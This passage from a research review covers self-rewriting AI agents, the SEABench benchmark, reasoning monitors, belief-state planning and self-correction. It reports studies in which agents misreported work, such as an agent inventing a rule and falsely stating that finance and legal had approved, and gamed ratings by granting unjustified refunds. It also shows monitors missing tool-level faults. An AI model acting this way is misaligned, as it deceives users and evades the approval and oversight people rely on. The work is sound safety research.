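Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only goals given in a prompt, not goals acquired in training. This limitation matters even more for goals that an agent forms itself. Their measures require a list of right and wrong stocks, which exists because the experimenters chose the goal. If the agent that laid out pictures on the simulated island had switched to juggling, an observer would have had to decide whether it had finished its project, reconsidered it or lost track of it before calling the change drift.

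*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying what agents do without an assigned rival goal. The researchers gave 21 agents realistic scenarios with no malicious instructions and used another language model to judge whether the agents' plans were harmful. In one example, an agent that summarises records for a busy hospital decides to send patient files to an outside service because it would be faster. They found such behaviour common across models. This shows that an agent can depart from what people want without being urged to, but a harmful choice in one scenario is weak evidence that the agent has a goal it would keep pursuing.

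An experimenter could compare chosen and assigned goals directly by letting one agent choose a project, then assigning the same project to a fresh copy through its prompt. Both would face the same distractions and the same good reason to stop. If the agent that chose the project resisted the distractions better and still stopped for the good reason, its choice would have added something that the instruction did not. Both agents would need equally long records of work on the project, because imitation of past actions could otherwise produce the same difference. Neither agent could be allowed to edit its standing instructions, since doing so could turn a temporary drift into a lasting change.

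## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or code

An agent that drifts during one job usually starts the next from its original instructions. But a self-evolving agent can edit the instructions, memories, tools or code that govern its later work, so both good ideas and mistakes can affect every later task.

### How an agent makes a change last

Das and colleagues study a cycle in which an agent acts on a task, reflects on the feedback, writes some of the lessons into a lasting part of itself and starts the next task with those changes.

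Suppose a delivery robot keeps arriving late in the mornings. It might record that the lift is crowded before nine, then add an instruction to its procedures file to take the ramp at that time. The next morning it takes the ramp without working this out again.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide what such an agent can rewrite into the language model, whose weights change through further training, and the scaffold around it, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control code. They describe changes to the weights as slower but more stable than changes to the scaffold.

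Any agent that rewrites itself needs a way to tell good rewrites from bad ones. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules, relied heavily on its user for this. According to Ren and colleagues, the user interpreted the program's output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one coding agent, which writes a modified version of its own code. The system tests this version on programming tasks, instead of requiring a proof as the original Gödel machine did, and adds it to an archive. Any version in the archive can become the parent of later ones. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this process raised the success rate on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

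People wrote the procedure for choosing what the Darwin Gödel Machine should improve next, and the agent can't edit it. The agent can still become better at improving itself, because it is tested on programming tasks and rewriting an agent is also a programming task. Getting better at a different kind of task, such as writing poems, would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

Hyperagents removes this restriction by combining two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. At the start, the task agent made a single call to a language model, and the meta agent had one instruction, to modify any part of the code. The language model's weights never changed.

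Every modified version that runs joins the archive, so weak versions survive too. Selection determines which versions produce descendants. The chance that version $i$ becomes the next parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the version's score on the tasks, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average score of the three best versions, and $n_i$ is the number of working versions it has already produced. For example, if an archive contains a version that scored 0.5 and has produced four working versions, one that scored 0.4 and has produced one, and one that scored 0.3 and has produced none, their weights are 0.146, 0.25 and 0.269. The best version then has a 22% chance of becoming the next parent, and the worst has a 40% chance. Giving less weight to versions that have already produced many others keeps the search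 from concentrating on a single successful line.

In the main experiment, the agents had to improve at two tasks at once. One was to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper. The other was to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During development the robot had to walk forwards, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 rounds and measured the median score on tasks that had played no part in development:

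| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

With a fixed meta agent, the system could still rewrite the task agent but could not improve how it did so. Without an archive, each new version replaced its parent, so the system could not return to an earlier version after a bad change. The full system did significantly better than either of these, and better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Its lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant.

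The zeros exaggerate the differences in paper review. The starting agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the language model couldn't judge papers, so part of the early improvement came from learning to format its answers. The median of five runs can also be 0 even if some of them succeed. The confidence interval for the version without an archive reached 0.560, so at least one of its runs must have done fairly well.

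On Polyglot, Hyperagents raised success from 8.4% to 26.7%. That is comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed Hyperagents for programming.

### Learning how to improve

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agents had learned something general. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. The median gain was 0 for the starting meta agent and 0.630 for complete agents from the earlier runs.

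The gain was almost as large, at 0.620, when the researchers transferred only the evolved meta agent, but it was 0.100 when they transferred only the evolved task agent. The transfer mainly carried over a way of making improvements. The evolved meta agents had given themselves a record of how each version performed and a memory for ideas about why changes had worked or failed. This is meta-learning in code instead of in weights, and it transferred to a kind of task that had not appeared in the earlier runs.

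The benefit may be mostly speed. In a longer test of 200 rounds, in which the meta agents could also keep changing, the transferred agents reached 0.640 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, so the results don't demonstrate the accelerating self-improvement that motivates the work.

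### Who sets the standard

The agents could rewrite their prompts, tools, memory and control flow, but not the evaluator, the tasks, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the formula for choosing parents. So the designers' score determined which versions had descendants.

In an additional experiment, the newest agent could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. Within a few rounds of every run, the agents invented rules that balanced choosing high-scoring versions with choosing untried ones. The average test score on the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own formula, but these differences were not statistically significant. The agents changed only how the system searched for good scores, and the evaluator still defined what counted as a good score.

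In one run, the agent noted that version 55 was 63% accurate at predicting paper decisions but rejected too many papers. By version 66, it was accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The agent traced the problem to wording that made it too lenient, and replaced that wording with explicit grounds for rejection. It revised its method sensibly in light of the evidence, but that evidence was agreement with past conference decisions. The agent could not make the evaluator reward anything else, such as finding good papers that the conferences had rejected.

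A fixed evaluator doesn't guarantee that agents pursue what its designers wanted. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent could learn to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. Hiding the test tasks prevents the agent from copying the answers, but it could still exploit flaws in the training score.

### The case for agents that manage their own learning

The success of editable meta agents bears on an argument that Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, had made earlier. They hold that lasting self-improvement requires metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own learning. They divide it into three parts:

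- knowledge of one's abilities, of what a task demands and of the available ways to learn;
- planning what to learn and how to learn it;
- evaluation of how well the learning went, so that the next plan is better.

An athlete who takes up a new sport might know that she has endurance but lacks agility, plan a series of drills, and hire a coach when practising alone stops helping. For most self-improving agents, people make such decisions in advance by supplying the set of tasks, the rule for choosing among them, the learning method and the measure of success.

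Liu and van der Schaar compare several systems. STaR trains a language model on those of its own lines of reasoning that led to correct answers. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, chooses what to attempt next and saves each new skill as a short program. Hyperagents came later, but the same questions apply to it:

| Decision | STaR | Voyager | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do? | the agent doesn't assess this | the agent tracks its skills | the agent keeps records of its performance |
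| What should it learn? | people choose the tasks | the agent chooses | people choose the tasks |
| How should it learn? | people fix the method | people fix the method | the agent can rewrite the method |
| Is the learning working? | people supply the correct answers | the agent counts skills and items, but doesn't revise its method | people supply the score, and the agent interprets it |

The argument against leaving these decisions to people is that a fixed learning procedure may stop working when the tasks change or the agent becomes more capable. For example, a system that learns by checking its own answers will stop improving if its ability to produce answers outgrows its ability to check them.

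Liu and van der Schaar base their argument on a few examples and say that it needs systematic testing. The Hyperagents results partially support it. A hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did nearly as well as Hyperagents on the tasks it was adapted to, but its agents' earlier experience did not help them when they moved to grading mathematics. An editable learning procedure therefore helped most when the task changed, as the argument predicts.

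The framework counts a decision as the agent's own if the agent makes it during learning, even if people built the agent to do so. By that standard, an agent could direct its own learning without self-generated motivation. It could assess itself, plan its practice and revise its methods very well while pursuing a score it never questions. Liu and van der Schaar want people and agents to share decisions, with oversight that develops along with the agent, because an agent that directs its own learning may acquire unsafe behaviour or learn to exploit its reward.

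### Updates that weaken safeguards

An update that raises an agent's target score can also damage something the score doesn't measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) looked for this effect in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

The tests of weight changes included models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model generates programming problems and learns from solving them. All of these models gradually became less safe on standard tests, although the training problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A second system, which learned to operate a computer, lost its earlier habits of refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites.

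Memory alone could have a similar effect. One coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and saved the strategies it had learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Shao and colleagues then added an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently, which raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

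In another experiment, the researchers gave seven models memories of earlier conversations in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback each action had received. Leading models often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even when it harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. No model did anything unsafe in these cases without the memories. The researchers wrote most of the memories by hand, so the experiment shows that biased memories can cause unsafe behavior, but not how often agents acquire them.

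They also let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, testing it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until the test at round 60, when its safety collapsed. In the preceding ten rounds, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A single rewarded action may therefore be enough to redirect an agent, although this was one simulation with a small test.

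To test tool-making, Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar jobs. An agent might write a tool to unpack a compressed file, then be given a file designed to overwrite something important. On average, the agents handled the second job unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool was insecure or because they used a sound tool without a necessary check. The researchers also hid malicious instructions in popular software projects, and even the most cautious model rejected only 7.3% of them. When explicitly told to assess safety first, it rejected 69.0%.

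Even innocent-looking changes to workflow could do harm. One system rearranged the steps its agents followed to write code, and ended up with a workflow that produced three answers and combined them. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request tended to be the most harmful.

### SEABench and its paired agents

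Comparing an agent's safety before and after many updates doesn't show whether a particular failure came from those updates, because an agent may behave differently on two attempts at the same task by chance. SEABench therefore pairs each evolving agent with an otherwise identical one that cannot change itself.

The agents work as a personal assistant to a fictional user, with access to 89 linked files of emails, appointments, bank records and other data. The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks, and in each the agent can edit one part of itself, either its controller files, its memory, or its tools and skills. The sequences cover four areas of work and four kinds of harm: breaches of privacy, rules carried into the wrong setting, invented facts, and weakened requirements for permission. In each sequence, the agent first does five tasks during which it can change itself, then takes five safety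 tests with further changes switched off. Das and colleagues ran all 480 tasks with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave 240 safety tests per model and 720 in all.

Self-evolution made the agents more capable. On the safety tests, which also required them to finish a job, the evolving agents completed 47.2% of the jobs, compared with 35.7% for the unchanging agents. Completion rose by 2.5 to 33.8 percentage points for eight of the nine combinations of model and surface. It fell by 12.5 points for Kimi K2.5 with tools and skills, because the tools the model wrote were less useful outside the tasks it had written them for.

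The evolving agents failed 43.9% of the safety tests, with large differences between models. Kimi K2.5 failed 60.8%, Grok 4.3 failed 40.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna failed 30.0%. Tools and skills were the riskiest thing to edit:

| What the agent could edit | Safety tests failed, all three models | Share of Kimi K2.5's failures caught by a reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Controller files | 38.8% | 90.0% |
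| Memory | 37.1% | 88.9% |
| Tools and skills | 55.8% | 54.8% |

The unchanging agents failed none of the 720 tests because Das and colleagues kept only tests that those agents passed. An automatic process then reworded each task up to five times to find cases where the evolving agent failed and the unchanging one did not. This method is good for finding failures, but it can't show how often they would occur in ordinary use.

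The full set of candidate tests gives a less one-sided comparison. Across 3,435 attempts each, the evolving agents failed 32.2% of the time and the unchanging agents 24.3%. Only the evolving agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanging one in 242. So self-evolution probably made failures more common, but by much less than the headline figures suggest. Even these numbers are not base rates, because the process was still searching for wording that would make evolving agents fail.

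Kimi K2.5, one of the language models under test, judged whether agents had completed tasks and behaved safely, and it also reworded the tasks. On 70 safety judgements that people also made, it missed no failures and raised two false alarms. These checks didn't cover its judgements about whether a self-update had caused a failure. Das and colleagues also acknowledge that their pairs show the effect of self-evolution as a whole. To attribute a failure to one rule, they would need a second agent that differed only in lacking that rule.

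### Reading the agent's reasoning

Das and colleagues examined the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 wrote before answering. Evolved agents kept unsupported claims in 69.6% of their records, compared with 43.3% for unchanging agents. They recognised a safety limit but overrode it in 39.2% of their records, compared with 20.8% for unchanging agents. The researchers used such patterns to build a monitor that could stop an answer before it reached the user. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly stopped 11 of 113 safe ones, an accuracy of 82.3%.

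The monitor was least effective with tools because the fault may lie in a tool's code, so an agent can use the tool without its reasoning showing any sign of a risky plan. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a tool for organising hiking trips that hid booking references only if the agent switched that option on. When it later drafted a reply to a hiking club, it included a version with the references visible.

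A much larger share of the monitor's alarms would also be false in ordinary use, where harmful answers should be rarer. In its test, 41% of the answers were harmful. If only 1% of 10,000 answers were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the monitor would catch about 71 of the 100 harmful answers and wrongly stop about 964 safe ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. The monitor also needs access to the agent's full reasoning. Grok 4.3 encrypts its reasoning, and the summaries available for GPT-5.6 Luna left out too much detail for a reliable comparison.

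### How one rule spread

Das and colleagues describe a case that shows how a convenient rule can cause trouble later. Kimi K2.5 began with controller files that included safety instructions about seeking the user's approval. During the tasks in which it could change itself, it added a rule that, when a situation needed approval, it should assume the standard limits on delegated authority and note where that authority came from.

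Such a rule can be useful. An assistant that prepares administrative documents may come across dozens of small items that need approval. If the user has already delegated decisions of that size, asking about each one would waste time, and a note of the source would let the user check.

In a later test, the user asked for an email telling a supplier's coordinator that a record was still awaiting follow-up from the purchasing department, with the full background in the style of earlier documents. The agent treated approvals that were still needed as already given. It produced a detailed packet stating that internal approvals were complete and that finance and legal had cleared the matter. The packet also claimed authority to grant five-day extensions.

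The rule had no limit on the kind of decision, the amount of money or the recipient, so it covered both routine internal forms and commitments to outside companies. A narrower rule could have kept most of the benefit, for instance one that applied only to internal documents and only where a file recorded the delegation.

Other cases are weaker evidence. In one, Grok 4.3 wrote a rule that all benefits paperwork must include complete membership numbers, and later included such numbers and bank details in a casual message to a friend about dinner. But the test request had asked for those details, so the rule was not the only possible reason the agent disclosed them.

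### Changes of method or changes of goal?

Hyperagents is a fairly clear case of agents changing their methods, because they could not alter the evaluator. Any goal change was at most goal selection, as when an agent decided to work on its leniency before anything else.

The customer-service agent is harder to classify. Giving refunds was a new method if its goal was high ratings, but if its goal was to serve the business fairly, it had begun to pursue a different goal. To test whether the agent has come to value refunds for themselves, an experimenter could tell it that nobody will record the next customer's rating. The agent should then continue giving unjustified refunds if it values them for themselves, and stop if it gives them for the sake of ratings.

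Changes of method and changes of standard are even harder to tell apart in controller files, because one sentence can change both. Kimi K2.5's rule about approval looks like a shortcut, but it also changed part of the standard the designers had written. The original instructions required the user's approval for a job to be done properly, and under the new rule the agent could treat a job as finished without it.

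A variation on the supplier case could separately test whether the agent's goal still included getting approval. The experimenter would add a record showing that the finance department had refused the request. If the rule was only a shortcut for working out whether approval existed, the agent should correct the email when it finds the refusal. If it reads the refusal and still writes that finance has agreed, approval is probably no longer a condition of success. A control agent without the rule should receive the same record, to check whether the model would have overlooked the refusal anyway.

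The feedback agents received may explain why such rules appear without any new motive. During the tasks in which agents could change themselves, Das and colleagues told them how well they had completed each job but never how safely. An update process that receives only this signal can favor rules that help finish jobs but not conditions that slow them down. Automatically reversing changes would not solve the problem if it relied on the same signal. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues designed an algorithm that undid self-modifications that did not increase the long-term rate of reward, but it would have kept a harmful rule that raised that rate.

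This suggests a way to test how deep a change goes. An experimenter could show an agent the safety failure caused by a harmful rule it wrote, then let it edit its files again. Some agents might delete or narrow the rule, which would indicate that the original standard still had some influence, perhaps through the model's weights. Others might keep the rule and add a sentence justifying it. Restoring the old file would remove the rule in either case, but an agent that had justified the rule might well write it again.

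## Tests of planning under uncertainty and self-correction

An agent that rewrites its own rules has to predict the effects of each change and notice afterwards if the change was a mistake. Researchers have tested both abilities in language models, mostly on puzzles, games and household tasks. These tests don't involve changing goals, but a model that plans badly or overlooks its errors in a simple game is unlikely to do better when it revises its own goals.

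### Acting on a belief

A delivery robot can't see whether a lift is working until it gets there, and it can never directly see whether its owner still wants parcels before noon. Its situation is partially observable, meaning it can't see everything that matters to its choice. An agent in this position can keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and update it much as the lever-pulling agent did.

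The tiger problem is a standard example with two states. A tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the other door earns 10, and opening the tiger's door costs 100. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. The agent begins with no idea where the tiger is:

| Sounds heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
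|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| left, left, right | 0.85 | −6.5 |

Opening the right-hand door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 91% sure that the tiger is on the left. The agent becomes that sure after hearing two sounds that agree, but not after only one.

If $b(s)$ is the agent's belief in state $s$, its belief after taking action $a$ and observing $o$ is

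$$b_{\text{new}}(s') \propto Z(o \mid s', a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $T$ is the probability that the action turns state $s$ into state $s'$, and $Z$ is the probability of the observation in that new state. The sum predicts how the world may have changed, and $Z$ corrects the prediction using what the agent observed.

The prediction matters for goals because people's wishes change. If there is a 10% chance that the tiger switches doors after the agent has heard two sounds on the left, the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left should fall from 0.97 to 0.88 without any new sound, and opening the other door is no longer worth the risk. Likewise, a robot that asked its owner about noon deliveries a year ago should ask again if acting on an outdated answer would be harmful.

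### Giving a model the probabilities

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested three versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 40 tiger games each. In the first, a separate program calculated the belief and GPT-4o received only the resulting probabilities. In the second, GPT-4o received only the latest sound. In the third, it kept its own written summary of what it believed.

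The version with calculated probabilities listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door, and it chose the safe door in 38 games (95%). The other two versions never chose to listen. They relied on a single sound in every game and chose the safe door in 32 (80%), so keeping a belief in words made no difference. The true advantage may be smaller, because the version with calculated probabilities succeeded in 84% of games in a separate run of 25 with the same settings.

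The results were less clear in a simulated attack on a computer network with 64 hidden states. The version with written summaries had the highest average reward, but the differences were too uncertain to rank the three versions. The hidden state didn't change in either test while the agent was gathering evidence, so the results don't show whether the method helps an agent recognise that its evidence is out of date.

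The program also needs people to list the possible states and supply the probabilities. It can't find the right answer if that answer isn't on the list, and Dewey's pool of candidate utility functions has the same limitation.

In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents decide when to consult a belief. The agents used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B or Claude Sonnet 4.6 and played three text games, one about household chores, one about school science experiments and one about moving around a grid. In the household game, an agent could ask where an egg might be, and a program would list the possible places with their probabilities. If the egg was equally likely to be in any of ten places and the agent had searched four without finding it, the program would give each of the other six a probability of one in six.

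Every agent did better when it could consult the belief and use a program to check whether its planned actions were valid. Sonnet 4.6 was already close to the maximum score on chores and science, so the belief mainly saved it a few steps there, but it improved substantially in the grid world. In another test, Kumar and colleagues made some hiding places in the household game more likely than others. Agents that saw the probabilities finished tasks in fewer steps than agents that saw only a list of possible places.

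Some of these gains came from extra information, because the researchers wrote the beliefs by hand using their knowledge of where the game can place objects. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that was in the rubbish bin. Without the belief, it ran out of moves after searching many places, including some where the game never puts eggs. The belief gave it a list that left those places out. A version that only recorded what the agent had already seen helped less, but it also lacked this knowledge of the game. The experiments therefore showed that the models could use a good belief, but did not test whether they could form one.

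### Long plans and cautious plans

An agent with incomplete information can either plan only as far as that information allows or assume the missing facts and plan all the way to its goal. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared these strategies in a game with nine rooms and a coin. The agent knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms were connected. A cautious agent planned only as far as a room it had not yet explored, looked around and planned again. An agent that planned all the way to the coin guessed the rest of the map and replanned when the game rejected a move.

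In some runs, the agents making long plans also received statistics about the maps, for example that room 2 was directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. The researchers tested three models on 100 maps. The table gives the average number of failed attempts per map, followed by the average number of calls to the model:

| Model | Cautious plans | Long plans | Long plans with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
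| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 failures, 4.43 calls | 2.69 failures, 3.68 calls | 1.51 failures, 2.51 calls |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.03 failures, 4.23 calls | 3.10 failures, 4.09 calls | 1.47 failures, 2.47 calls |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 failures, 4.45 calls | 2.61 failures, 3.61 calls | 1.62 failures, 2.62 calls |

All of these agents found the coin on at least 99 of the 100 maps. Without statistics, long plans saved less than one call per map and caused about three more failures. With statistics, long plans saved about 40% of calls but still failed more often than cautious plans. In a household game without statistics, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 2.67 failures with long plans and 0.14 with cautious ones, though long plans saved about two calls per task.

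Huang and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the agent began with long plans and became cautious after a certain number of failures. With statistics, Gemini averaged 1.09 failures and 2.90 calls per map using this approach. They recommend long plans where the agent has reliable information and can easily undo a failure, and cautious plans where failures are serious or irreversible.

The models tended to treat the statistics almost as facts. According to the statistics, room 1 was directly north of room 9 in 84% of maps. If this was independent of the link between rooms 1 and 2, going north and then east from room 9 to reach room 2 would work in only about 72% of maps. When Gemini had to write a formal description of the map for a separate planning program, it sometimes included a likely connection that it had already seen was missing. All the statistics were accurate, so the experiment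 didn't measure how much harm wrong ones would do.

These agents recovered from most of their wrong assumptions because the game rejected impossible moves. Similarly, a robot that wrongly assumes a corridor is open will discover its mistake when it reaches a locked door. But if it wrongly assumes that its owner no longer cares about punctuality and changes its goal to match, no obstacle will reveal the mistake, and it may find out only if the owner complains.

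### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

Intrinsic self-correction is a model's ability to find and fix its own errors without outside feedback. An agent needs it when the environment doesn't reveal its mistakes. Jie Huang and colleagues challenged early optimism about this ability in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to reconsider it without such feedback. Critics also noted that some reported successes depended on access to the correct answers. If a program asks a model to try again only when its answer is wrong, the model can't replace a right answer with a wrong one.

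Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, divided the ability into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the faulty step and producing a correct answer. Li gave three models, all now old, 500 of the harder problems from a set of school maths questions, then tested them on the ones they had got wrong:

| Model | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers | Errors detected | Errors corrected on request | Errors corrected within three rounds |
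|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 60.8% |

The weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. GPT-3.5's errors were mostly in arithmetic, which a second attempt can easily fix, while DeepSeek more often misunderstood the problem. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the true difference in one-step correction could be small or even reversed. The models also classified their own errors, which is doubtful evidence when their ability to recognise errors is in question.

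Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it detected, probably because solving a problem again can produce the right answer even if the model never detects the error. Giving a model its own guess about where the error was lowered the correction rate for GPT-3.5 and Claude but raised DeepSeek's from 16.7% to 26.7%, although Li writes that the hints harmed all three models.

A more serious limitation is that Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so a model that labeled every answer as wrong would have scored 100%.

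### When a second look helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, let five newer models reconsider all their answers, right and wrong. The tasks differed in how easily a model could check an answer. In a satisfiability puzzle, for example, the model must label each of several statements true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list.

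The models improved most on these puzzles. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65% correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. No model spoiled more than 2.1% of its answers. On two harder sets of multiple-choice questions, the models spoiled many more. The percentages below are shares of all the answers a model gave:

| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5: errors fixed | Claude Haiku 4.5: right answers spoiled | Gemini Pro: errors fixed | Gemini Pro: right answers spoiled |
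|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability puzzles | 17.9% | 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Difficult reasoning questions | 12.8% | 13.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Expert-level questions | 11.0% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

Gemini Pro here means Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except on the expert-level questions, where the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the subtasks of the reasoning benchmark, the average gain tended to be larger when answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). Two other language models rated how easy the answers were to verify, so the correlation depends partly on their ratings.

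In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, and many clues may be reasonable. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models scored higher after reconsidering, so this was a failure of one model on one task. An agent that treated its goals this way would change them almost every time someone asked it to reconsider.

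Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models whose weights are public on reading comprehension, school maths and causal reasoning. Always accepting the second answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 reading tests, 10 of 28 maths tests and 9 of 26 causal tests. Zhang explains the change in accuracy with a short formula:

$$\Delta = (1 - A)\,R - A\,H$$

$A$ is the initial accuracy, $R$ is the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and $H$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. Llama-3.1-70B began the reading test with 89.3% of its answers right. It repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. Because it had far more right answers to spoil, it spoiled 159 and repaired 122, a net loss of 1.1 percentage points. With the same rates and an initial accuracy of 60%, it would have gained almost 11 points. A more accurate agent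 therefore has more to lose from reconsidering, unless it also spoils a smaller share of its right answers.

The wording of the request also mattered. In Zhang's comparison of five instructions on the reading test, a neutral request did the least damage on average, and more forceful requests to switch answers changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Pressing an agent to reconsider its goal may therefore change the goal without giving the agent any reason to change it.

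Zhang also trained programs to predict from a model's first answer whether to ask for a second. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading test, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but selective revision raised it to 86.0%. Selective revision can miss useful revisions, however. On causal reasoning, a Qwen coding model improved from 56.1% to 83.7% when it always revised, but did not improve when a program chose whether it should revise. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

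### Confidence and outside feedback

If a model's confidence reflected how likely it was to be right, an agent could reconsider only its doubtful decisions. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested whether confidence tracked accuracy in several mid-2026 frontier models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in the older GPT-4o. The models had to match three handwritten answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. For five of the six models, higher confidence did not correspond to greater accuracy.

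With no background information about the answers, Claude Fable 5 made 94% of the matches correctly and reported an average confidence of 67%. DeepSeek V4 made 23% correctly, with an average confidence of 88%. After learning the correct ages, DeepSeek V4 named stereotyping as a cause in 68 of 114 explanations. A fluent explanation of an error is therefore weak evidence that a model can avoid it, though each session started afresh, so these explanations could not help in later ones. The study used only three texts, chosen because they defied expectations, so its results may not hold for other kinds of judgement.

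Outside feedback can supply information that the model lacks. A test may show that a program crashes, a search may turn up a contrary fact, or the owner may say that the parcel went to the wrong desk. In Huang and colleagues' coin game, such feedback allowed agents that had guessed wrongly several times to succeed on nearly every map. But the improvement depends on the quality of the feedback. An agent can learn the wrong lesson from a high rating, as the customer-service agent did when it learned to give unjustified refunds.

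Feedback can also make a model appear better at detecting errors than it is. *LUCID* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5-mini judged whether steps in mathematical reasoning were sound. In the full set, 91.6% of the steps were sound, so a judge could score well by rarely objecting. On a balanced set of 84 sound and 84 unsound steps, adding feedback to the prompt raised accuracy only from 57.1% to 58.3%. The reported scores imply that this gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from six to three, while the number of unsound steps the model caught fell from 18 to 17.

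### Rare reasons to change and many chances to fail

The same problem arises if good reasons to change a goal are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of situations warrant a goal change, and an agent detects 90% of them but also changes its goal in 5% of the other situations. In 10,000 situations:

- 200 warrant a change, and the agent changes its goal in 180 of them;
- 9,800 don't warrant a change, and the agent changes its goal in 490 of them.

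The agent makes 670 changes, of which 180, or about 27%, are warranted. Detecting every warranted change would raise that share only to about 29%. For 90% of its changes to be warranted, the agent would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2% while still detecting 90% of the warranted changes.

A second check could achieve much of this. The agent could change its goal only when a second judge agreed. If that judge had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 87% of the changes would be warranted, but the agent would miss 38 warranted changes instead of 20. A model that checks its own decision is unlikely to be independent, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. Asking the owner, or testing the assumption behind the change, is more likely to expose the mistake.

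A second illustration concerns an agent that keeps revising itself. If each revision is sound with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that 100 revisions are all sound is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

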